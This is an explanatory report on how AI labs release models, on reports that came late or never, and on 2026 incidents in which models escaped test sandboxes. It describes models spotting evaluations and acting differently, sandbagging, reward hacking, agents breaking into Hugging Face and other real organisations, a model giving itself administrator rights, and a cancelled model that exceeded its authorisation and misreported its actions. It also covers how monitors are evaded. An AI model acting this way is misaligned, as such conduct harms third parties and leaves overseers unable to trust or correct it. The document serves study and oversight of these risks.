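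A lab that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can no longer withdraw the model. Anyone can copy the weights, run them privately and train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Even if the lab later publishes a safer successor, people can keep their copies of the original.

| How the model reaches the world | What the lab can still do about a flaw | What it cannot undo |
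|---|---|---|
| Hosted release | Restore an older version, tighten the filters or close access, often within days | Harm already done, and any code or instructions that users have kept |
| Internal deployment | Stop the model and withdraw its permissions immediately | Its influence on code, data and later models, unless staff can trace it |
| Actions against third parties | Stop the model, warn the victims and help them to repair the damage | Leaked secrets, injuries and some financial losses |
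| Open weights | Warn users and publish a safer model | Copies in other people's hands |

A safeguard that works well for a hosted model can be almost useless once the model's weights are published. Bowen and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, which both answered 70% to 75% of questions about potentially dangerous chemistry correctly. GPT-4o complied with about half of the researchers' dangerous requests, and o1 with fewer than 15%. They concluded that o1 appeared safe to offer as a hosted service as long as OpenAI kept its weights secure. If OpenAI published the weights of both models, o1's higher refusal rate would make little difference, because users could train it to comply. The models are old and the researchers chose their safety thresholds only for illustration, but the reasoning applies to newer models.

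A lab can easily stop using a model internally, but it can be hard to undo what the model has already done. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), before its release the new model helped the company's engineers with jobs moving software between systems that would otherwise have been infeasible. If a lab later found that such a model had been careless or deceptive, staff would have to check everything the model had worked on.

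Anthropic's *Risk Report* addresses this problem with separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats from internal use, and concludes that the company would probably prevent catastrophic harm from either. It makes another argument about "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does poor work across many tasks. This would be an extreme form of Cooper's undiscovered rework, since the lab would count the tasks as finished and build on them.

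### Models that recognise tests

Engineers can use a load test to predict how a steel beam will behave in a bridge, because the beam bends the same way in the laboratory. A language model, however, can detect signs that it is being tested and may then act differently.

In December 2026 AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a summary of what it had learned by testing models before their release. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), warns that many of the properties that allow people to oversee AI are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

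In 96% of runs, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), also gives this figure. The 96% does not measure how often the model believed it was being evaluated, or how often considering the possibility changed its behaviour.

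Anthropic's own tests supported the same conclusion. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic said this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Counting voiced suspicions may also miss some cases. In its system card for the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model did not always state its awareness of tests.

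Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal activity to look for unspoken awareness of being tested. An AI judge then scored each test from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that this awareness was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of cases, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong that reports these figures, credits the company for measuring awareness but objects that the company barely estimates how much the model's behaviour changes, or in which direction.

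The size of that effect matters a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in ten has a hidden fault that would cause serious misbehaviour in real use. A set of tests catches 90% of the faulty models and never fails a sound one. Only 1.1% of the models that pass are then faulty. If half of the faulty models recognise the tests and behave well during them, that share rises to 5.8%. If nine in ten do, it rises to 9.2%, which is so close to the original 10% that a pass gives the lab almost no information.

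Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran simulated versions of the test behind AISI's July incident. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

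Failed tests are thus more informative than passed ones. Experts disagree about how much this undermines the tests labs rely on. Researchers interviewed 25 specialists for AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* and found them divided over whether tests that stage temptations to misbehave produce meaningful evidence. The researchers also concluded that current oversight methods largely work well for today's systems but depend on properties that may not last.

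### Which early starts are tolerable?

In Krishnan and colleagues' terms, knowledge about a model's safety evolves slowly. The range of possible abilities narrows during training, but some behaviour becomes apparent only when many people use the model. A short wait may therefore reveal little, and the case for an early start depends mostly on sensitivity.

Sensitivity is low for a hosted chatbot with an irritating manner. The lab can release it and make small corrections, like painters who follow the crew along a bridge deck and touch up patches. Sensitivity is high for open weights, and releasing them is more like pouring concrete around steel bars that may be in the wrong place. The kind of harm also matters. A hosted model that could help someone start an epidemic is highly sensitive, even though the lab can switch it off in a minute, because one user may need its help only once.

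AI partly meets the conditions that made overlap tolerable in weapons and vaccine programmes. One part can be changed without rebuilding the rest, at least for safeguards outside the model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards. When Fable's filters block a request about hacking or biology, an older model answers instead. Pogorelec reports that these filters blocked about 55% fewer requests in early tests than Fable 5.1's filters did, and that Anthropic considers them just as robust. Faults within the trained network are harder to isolate. OpenAI meant its GPT-4o update to improve the model, but the update also made it flatter users.

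Some kinds of AI release are much easier to reverse than others, so there is no single answer on reversibility, but maturity is a clear weakness. Campos and colleagues noted in early 2025 that nobody had demonstrated how to give strong assurance that a large language model with dangerous abilities was safe. Almost two years later, Taylor and colleagues wrote that developers still could not guarantee that their systems would always behave as intended.

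Some flaws take longer to discover than others. Millions of people could notice GPT-4o's flattery, and OpenAI acted within days. One of Anthropic's four security incidents took place in January 2026, but the company did not find it until August, after an earlier search had missed the relevant records.

The last condition is that someone must be able and willing to stop the work. A lab's managers can halt a training run or close a service faster than any official could shut down a building site. It is less certain that they would be willing to, since they are also responsible for meeting the release date. Anthropic reviews its models before internal deployment, but a company's review of its own product is a weaker check than the FDA's review of the COVID-19 vaccines.

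Some AI developers reply that construction is the wrong standard, because a town builds its school once while a lab releases a new model every few months. They argue that frequent small releases, an approach OpenAI calls iterative deployment, are safer than rare large ones because each release adds only a little new ability, users find faults that the tests missed, and the next version corrects them.

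Pogorelec reports some evidence for this from a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Bridge designers have no comparable chance to try again within the year.

It is less clear how much of that improvement would carry over to real use, because Mythos 5.2 is also more likely to suspect it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because their training improved or because they detect that they are being evaluated.

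Small steps can also add up without anyone deciding to take a large one. Mowshowitz thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2's modest gains in biology had made it dangerous, but he doubted that Anthropic's method would give warning before further gains made a later model dangerous.

Frequent releases help only if the lab finds a fault before building much on top of it. Suppose a lab releases a model every two months and uses each one to help train the next. If a fault takes seven months to find, as Anthropic's January incident did, three successors will already be in use. The lab may have four models to correct, along with any code and training data they helped to produce.

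## Which AI models were released before their safety work was complete?

A lab that releases a model without a safety report has not necessarily skipped the tests, though critics often conclude that it has. It may have skipped them, but it may also have run them and kept the results private, tested a different version of the model, or tested the released version and got results it couldn't interpret.

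AI labs normally report their evaluations and safeguards in a system card, which some labs call a model card. If the card is missing, the lab may have run no tests, or it may have run them and not published the results. A published card may describe tests of a different version of the model, or tests that left an important question open. The table shows which of these cases best fits each of seven releases. No public evidence shows that a lab skipped safety testing entirely for any of the seven, although labs have left out particular tests.

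| Release | Safety report | What the evidence best supports |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI, February 2025) | Weeks late | Unclear whether testing or only publication was late |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, March 2025) | Three weeks late, with fuller results later | Google says it tested before release but published late |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI, April 2025) | None planned | Unclear what OpenAI tested |
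| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, May 2025) | On release | Tests left a question open |
| Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | Weeks late | Tests unpublished at first; later results may describe a changed version |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI, December 2025) | None of its own | Tests covered a related version |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI, March 2026) | None of its own | Tests covered a related version |

### Reports that came late

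Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model. Two weeks later it still had no model card, as Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. A spokesperson told them on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but did not answer when asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested it too.

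At the White House in July 2023, Google pledged to publish safety reports for major new models more powerful than any before them. It denied breaking its promises and called the model a "preview", although Google was making it widely available to American college students.

Google published its six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April. In it, the company promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, including one "coming soon". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, offered two possible explanations for the missing results (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, 2025). Google might still not have finished its safety testing, or it might have finished and adopted a policy of withholding results until the model left preview.

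The eventual results were reassuring. According to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Google concluded that the model had not crossed its danger thresholds for autonomy or for the kind of reasoning needed for deception. This doesn't show which of Bankston's explanations was right, because Google could have reached the same conclusion before or after the launch.

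OpenAI had already done something similar with Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. It published the system card weeks after the tool's first release. In April 2025, OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI did publish a report on its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

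OpenAI's argument is partly sound, because if a stronger model can't help an amateur make a virus, a weaker one probably can't either. But the comparison covers only ability. A weaker model may refuse fewer dangerous requests, and the stronger model's report can't show whether it does. Kahn and Nolan also point out that OpenAI had rated GPT-4o as posing some risk, though not enough to block release, and described GPT-4.1 as more capable. Nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4.1 posed enough risk to block release.

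xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, denied that it had done no testing. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reports that he said xAI had run dangerous-capability tests, but that he gave no results.

xAI had published the results by 20 August, the date on its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). On a test of practical virology, Grok 4 scored 60% through the developer interface and 71% in the web app, compared with 22% for human experts. It also beat experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, scoring 47% to their 38% through the developer interface. xAI judged the overall risk of misuse to be low, partly because it had added filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons.

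The card doesn't include the date xAI added those filters, so it is unclear how well protected the model was in July. It also describes the versions available to customers when it was written, and xAI had changed Grok 4's instructions since the launch. Users had found the model searching for Musk's opinions before answering political questions.

xAI discloses in the card that it did not test whether Grok 4 could help with radiological or nuclear weapons, on the grounds that governments restrict the necessary information and closely monitor the materials. Readers may find that reason unconvincing, but the disclosure lets them judge it for themselves.

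A late report matters more when a lab has published a model's weights. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of what seven companies had published by July 2025, lists no biological or chemical tests for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. xAI could add filters to Grok 4 after releasing it, but DeepSeek could not add them to copies of R1 that people had already downloaded.

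### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Its sources were eight people who worked for OpenAI or tested models for it, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). Some testers had less than a week for testing, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes a current tester who thought this was the time to be more cautious.

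Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The number of days spent testing can't show on its own whether he was right, because automation can cut some tests from a month to an afternoon. Other work is harder to speed up, such as a trial in which volunteers attempt a task with and without the model, or an expert's search for dangers that nobody has listed.

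According to The Decoder's account of the same newspaper report, OpenAI had run some tests on "checkpoints", intermediate versions of a model that engineers then continued to develop. A former technical employee called this bad practice, and more testing time would not fix it. OpenAI had also promised to give some models extra training in dangerous subjects, to find out how much harm a determined user could do with them. According to the newspaper, it had done this only with older and less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini included a result from this kind of test for GPT-4o but none for newer models.

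Testing an earlier checkpoint can be reasonable. A lab that waits for the final version has no time to fix what it finds, and each fix produces another version to test. xAI ran the tests for its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) on what it called a "near-final release checkpoint". How much the difference matters depends on what changed afterwards, which outsiders usually can't check.

### The Pro models

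OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of some models, which take longer to answer and cost much more. On 5 March 2026 it released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers only GPT-5.4 Thinking.

A LessWrong post, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), drew attention to the gap. "SOTA" means state of the art, and "evals" are evaluations. The problem was found by accident when one author, meaning to run a set of biology research questions called LAB-Bench on GPT-5.2 Thinking, ran it on GPT-5.2 Pro instead and spent $6,000 of a colleague's computing budget. The scores were surprisingly high. On questions about scientific figures, the Pro model scored roughly 78% without tools, about the same as Anthropic's later Claude Opus 4.6 with tools.

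Researchers looking for official results to compare with their own found that GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI had released on 11 December 2025, had no system card. Their best guess was that it was the world's strongest model for some sensitive biology tasks until Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026, and so the strongest model had no published safety tests for about two months.

The evidence for GPT-5.4 Pro is more indirect. The authors did not run their own biology tests on it, but inferred from OpenAI's published scores in other subjects that it would probably lead in biology as well. They could not know what OpenAI had tested privately, though they were willing to bet that it had tested Pro less than GPT-5.4 Thinking. They thought a catastrophe very unlikely, largely because OpenAI's filters also cover Pro.

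According to a correction added after publication, Pro models are probably the same network as the Thinking models, run to produce several lines of reasoning and select the best. Cards had also been missing since at least o3-pro, in 2025.

OpenAI's closest thing to a reply is two statements it made before the LessWrong post was published. In the o3-pro announcement, it referred readers to the o3 system card because o3-pro and o3 shared an underlying model. In the GPT-5 system card, it explained that it had not repeated most safety tests on the Pro version because the results for GPT-5 Thinking were "strong proxies". The post's title therefore overstates the problem if it means that nobody had tested the underlying model.

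A proxy can still understate what the Pro version can do. If a model answers a hard question correctly one time in five, a system that makes eight independent attempts and always recognises a correct answer will succeed 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). Real gains are smaller, since attempts tend to fail for the same reasons and the system may pick a wrong answer. According to the same GPT-5 card, OpenAI made an exception for biology and tested the Pro version there, because extra computing can raise scores and GPT-5 Thinking was already close to the "High" danger threshold.

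How much a missing test matters also depends on the safeguards already in place. OpenAI treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as having High capability in cybersecurity and protected it accordingly. If the Pro version was somewhat better at hacking but still at the High level, its existing safeguards were meant to cover it. The missing test mattered because it left open whether Pro had reached the next level, "Critical".

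Google, by contrast, published a separate *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) when it released a similar product, Deep Think, which is a slower and more thorough mode of Gemini 2.5.

### Stronger safeguards as a precaution

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a known gap in its safety case. The company sorts models and their safeguards into AI Safety Levels. A model needs the third level, ASL-3, if it could substantially help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. ASL-3 safeguards include filters for weapons-related requests and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

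Anthropic ran more than ten tests of Opus 4's biological risks, including a trial of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon, adversarial testing by outside experts, and an attempt to design DNA that would evade screening by companies that make it to order. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that the model had reached the ASL-3 threshold, so it released it with ASL-3 safeguards.

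Tests had failed to establish that Opus 4 could not give dangerous help. Because Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution, its safety case did not have to show this. The company could instead argue that the model would be safe enough even if it had that ability, because the safeguards would stop people from using it.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why this is often sensible. Suppose the stronger safeguards cost $20 million in engineering and lost business. If the model has the dangerous ability, the expected harm without the safeguards is $1 billion, and they would prevent 80% of it. The safeguards are then worth the money if the chance that the model has the ability is above 2.5%. A lab whose experts disagree about whether that chance is 10% or 40% doesn't need to settle the disagreement before deciding, because the safeguards are worth the money at either figure.

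The approach requires the lab to finish the safeguards before it needs them and to have evidence that they work. Otherwise, the safety case still has a gap, just in a different part. Precautions against biological weapons do nothing about dangers that nobody has thought to look for. They also hinder some legitimate users, such as a vaccine researcher whose questions the filter blocks. Most of these precautions are useless once a lab publishes the model's weights.

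### The releases of late 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, the day the model came out, and includes results from Britain's AI Security Institute and from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. OpenAI revised the alignment section six days later. It clarified which tests it had built after training and warned, more fully than on release day, that the absence of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable everywhere.

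OpenAI wrote an addendum instead of a new system card for GPT-6.1 Terra, a smaller update in October. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, again on the day it released the model.

SecureBio, an outside tester that works on biological risks, also gave dates for its work on GPT-6.2 Astra, which outside testers rarely do. It received access on 26 October and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several configurations of the same checkpoint. With the external filters switched off, an early configuration rarely refused requests for help in evading DNA screening, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of these requests. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release.

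The filters had blocked these requests throughout, so customers would probably have been protected anyway. But the fault left the model with one layer of defence instead of the two OpenAI had intended. SecureBio found the fault within days, which supports OpenAI's view that short tests can be worthwhile. OpenAI also had two and a half weeks left to fix it, whereas some of the testers in the 2025 newspaper report had less than a week for all their testing.

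Google's documents had improved a great deal since Gemini 2.5 Pro. In November 2025, Google published Gemini 3's model card and safety results at the same time as the model. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards, thought this was an improvement but objected that Google did not name its outside testers. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long, compared with six for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card, and has sections on independent testing and on whether the model recognises when it is being tested.

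Google now releases some models in stages, which makes their release dates harder to define. Mills (2026) reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that Google gave Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September. Google published its main safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* by Dragan and Popa (2026), on 13 October.

Google released its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to selected cybersecurity defenders on 28 October. It said it would release the model widely after gathering feedback and working on its guardrails (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). It did so on 10 November, and released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Google was open about starting before the safeguards were final, but it limited who could use the model in the meantime.

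It is less clear what Google published about the two later models, Carbon and Neon. A version of Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index, whose newest entry is from 5 November, lists Argon but not these two. Selected users already had Carbon by that date. But this version may predate the wider releases, so it doesn't establish that either model lacked a card when the public got it.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Its detailed safety results were public that month, and without them critics could not have disputed its biology threshold or its treatment of models that recognise tests. Their objections concern tests that left a question open.

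The most recent comparison for xAI is in its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), dated 7 April, which gives some results that are worse than Grok 4's. The newer model carried out 30% of the harmful tasks in a test of AI agents, up from 14%. Attempts to hijack it with hidden instructions succeeded 33% of the time, up from 2%. xAI may have changed how it ran the tests, but the figures are a reason not to assume that a new model is at least as safe as the last one. They don't show how xAI documented the Grok models it released later in the year.

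### What outsiders can infer from a missing report

A missing safety report is some evidence that testing was unfinished at release, but how strong that evidence is depends on the lab's publishing habits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that labs finish testing before 80 of every 100 releases and publish on time for 64 of those 80, but never publish on time for the 20 releases with unfinished tests. Then 36 releases have no report, and 20 of those had unfinished tests, so a missing report raises the chance of unfinished testing from 20% to 56%.

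If labs call every new model a preview and hold back all reports until the preview ends, as Bankston suspected Google of doing, every release will lack a report on the first day. Outsiders can then learn nothing about the testing from a missing report, so the chance remains 20%. A lab that publishes late as a matter of policy therefore makes it harder for outsiders to notice when something has gone wrong.

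If a lab releases a model without a model card, outsiders can be more confident that nobody independent could check the lab's safety argument when people began using the model. They can also compare the lab's conduct with its promises. But they cannot conclude from the missing card that the model was dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card for three weeks after release, and Google later said the model was below the company's danger thresholds.

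Anyone with enough money can test a hosted model after its release. The LessWrong post describes doing this by mistake. But outside testers normally get the version with safeguards. If it refuses to answer a question about viruses, they learn that the safeguard worked that time, not what the model knows. Only the lab, or a tester it gives special access, such as SecureBio, can switch the safeguards off.

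A list of releases also leaves out the models that labs held back, such as OpenAI's cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. It can therefore show that labs sometimes publish safety work late, but not how often they hold a model back because of its test results.

Even a published model card may not show whether safety work was complete before release. Samadi argues in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that a card should let readers trace a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. In the Grok 4 card, xAI reports high biology scores and describes the filters it added because of them. It gives overall refusal rates, but no separate figure for how often those filters catch dangerous biology questions.

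## What happened when AI training ran ahead of its safeguards in 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of hacking ability. Both companies had switched off safeguards for these tests because they assumed the models could not reach the outside world. Much of their other training and testing rested on similar assumptions, so they had to stop work and find out which of those were also in doubt.

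### Early warnings at OpenAI

In May and June OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to train several research models that it never planned to release. Many copies of each model worked at once as agents, which could run programs and use tools. Most were supposed to work alone, and many without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent left a message for the others on 12 May, and by 26 May an agent had reached the internet.

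An OpenAI team noticed both problems in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided that the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents overloaded a shared software service until it failed. Engineers rebuilt it, and OpenAI restarted its tests. The people leading the repair did not know how much the agents had been communicating. At the Quebec Bridge, too, the people who had measured the bent steel could not stop the work themselves.

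Training was part of the cause. OpenAI later found that during one training run the agents had increasingly looked for ways around their tasks and had sometimes earned rewards for it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model collects the reward without doing the task as the developers intended. A stronger sandbox may contain a model that has learned this habit, but it doesn't remove the habit.

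### The break-ins

OpenAI's worst incident happened during ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use flaws in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of the tasks may have no known solution. The agents rarely gave up on them, and 93% of the tasks they discussed in their messages during the incident were among those 198.

From 11 July, while looking for answers, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. They ran programs on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also got into OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets such as login credentials. An unreleased research model did most of this, with some involvement from GPT-5.6 Sol.

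Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI began investigating on 19 July, after an alert about its own systems. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's announcement, it connected the alert to the intrusion and learned that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six runs, which made up three incidents, a Claude model had broken into the systems of a real organisation. The earliest incident dated from April. In the most serious, the model got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data.

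Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in a partner's test environment had left the connection open, and neither company noticed. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which is hard to find by sampling. A random tenth of the records would have had only a 47% chance of including any of the six (1 − 0.9⁶). Six is a minimum, because this search missed the January incident that Anthropic found in August.

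OpenAI reported separate incidents in which its models had reached the public internet during tests run by outside organisations. Axios reports that Meta found its models had hacked real systems too.

### What was switched off or missing

| Safeguard | OpenAI's ExploitGym test | Anthropic's three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Filters against hacking requests | Switched off on purpose | Switched off on purpose |
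| Isolation from the internet | In place, but with flaws that nobody knew about | Missing because of a mistake in the set-up |
| Live monitoring of the model | Not running | Not running |
| Follow-up by staff | Staff saw early signs and let the work continue | Usually only automated checks on a sample of records |

In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it turned off the filters to measure the models' full hacking ability, which is the usual reason for doing so.

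That reason does not apply to monitoring, because software that only watches a model need not affect its score. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the ExploitGym test. Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening its security, but it admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

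OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. This may overstate how well the monitors would have worked, because OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved them. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and staff let the test continue after the June alert. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said that the AI tools investigators used to review the agents' records were "super, super unreliable" (Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*).

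### The August pauses

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each type of work separately before letting that work resume. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, though Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and tests continued.

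OpenAI said it was also slowing down because it had decided on 7 August that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. But a model from the same family had given itself administrator rights on one of OpenAI's internal systems during a separate test on 19 July.

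Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* that OpenAI's framework already required it to slow development if a model could open up new routes to severe harm. The August slowdown was therefore partly a response to an accident and partly a precaution OpenAI had promised in advance.

OpenAI used the time to build stronger sandboxes and extend its monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. Staff are now also expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. In June, the staff on duty had let a test continue without understanding what the agents were doing. Like a safety case, the new rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

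Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by then. The company also tested whether flawed training tasks could make a model misbehave. It trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

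This is stronger evidence about the cause than a review of old records, because Anthropic could compare the same model before and after the flawed training. It does not show how much such training contributed to the real incidents, and Anthropic does not think cheating is the only cause. When Anthropic later simulated one of the incidents, two newer models took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at concerning rates.

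### One model released, another cancelled

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first model to do so. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, said Astra could find new security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to use them with little human direction. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after deciding to slow the release, and restricted access to its strongest hacking tools.

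OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, as eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* notes, which weakened a safeguard OpenAI had just extended. OpenAI's monitoring does not depend entirely on written reasoning, however, because its first stage inspects the model's internal activity.

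Gioino reports that in late September OpenAI disclosed another sandbox escape and paused training for the second time in three months. News came a few days later that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was expected to be much better at working without human help.

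Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two tests (Kanchwala, 2026, *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*). One measured whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. An agent that was asked to tidy a calendar and also cancelled three meetings would fail the first test. If it then reported that it had only corrected some room numbers, it would fail the second too, and the user might not learn of the cancellations until it was too late to restore the meetings.

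OpenAI had also advertised GPT-6 Astra as better at staying within authorised limits less than a month earlier. The new model was worse at this, and OpenAI found out only because it tested for the same fault again. Developers who favour frequent small releases argue that each new model can correct the faults of the last, which did not happen here.

Outside experts welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt a rollout but wanted more information. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said such choices should not depend on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and said OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely this model was to cause harm.

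### Unreleased models in November

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after news of the cancellation. A week later, Mills (2026) reported a worse problem in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*: many employees at the two companies no longer believed that their most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies said some models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or misrepresented it.

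Some staff thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits before safety, and by then at least one employee at each company had resigned over the issue.

One proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only products built with them. This could stop outsiders from misusing the models, but it would not have prevented the July incidents, which all began in tests. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold models back even when doing so was costly, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow more time for security.

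That delay came earlier in a model's development than any of the summer's pauses. Pausing reinforcement learning interrupts work on a model that already exists, whereas delaying pretraining postpones the start of training. OpenAI, which also has guidelines on safety cases for training, told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Two dozen anonymous sources cannot show how common these fears are or how dangerous the models would be. But their account is plausible because an unreleased model caused most of the damage at Hugging Face, and the British government's testers also found that newer models were becoming harder to monitor.

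### How much work the labs had to redo

| When in 2026 | Lab | Work stopped, redone or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Discarded three days of a training run and resumed from an earlier copy |
| From April | Anthropic | Froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and withdrew more than 10% of them for repair |
| From April | Anthropic | Moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy |
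| July | OpenAI | Rebuilt a shared software service and shut down the research model |
| July and August | Anthropic | Stopped its tests of hacking ability, and paused riskier training environments for several weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, held its largest planned run and began rebuilding its sandboxes |
| September | OpenAI | Paused training again and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra |
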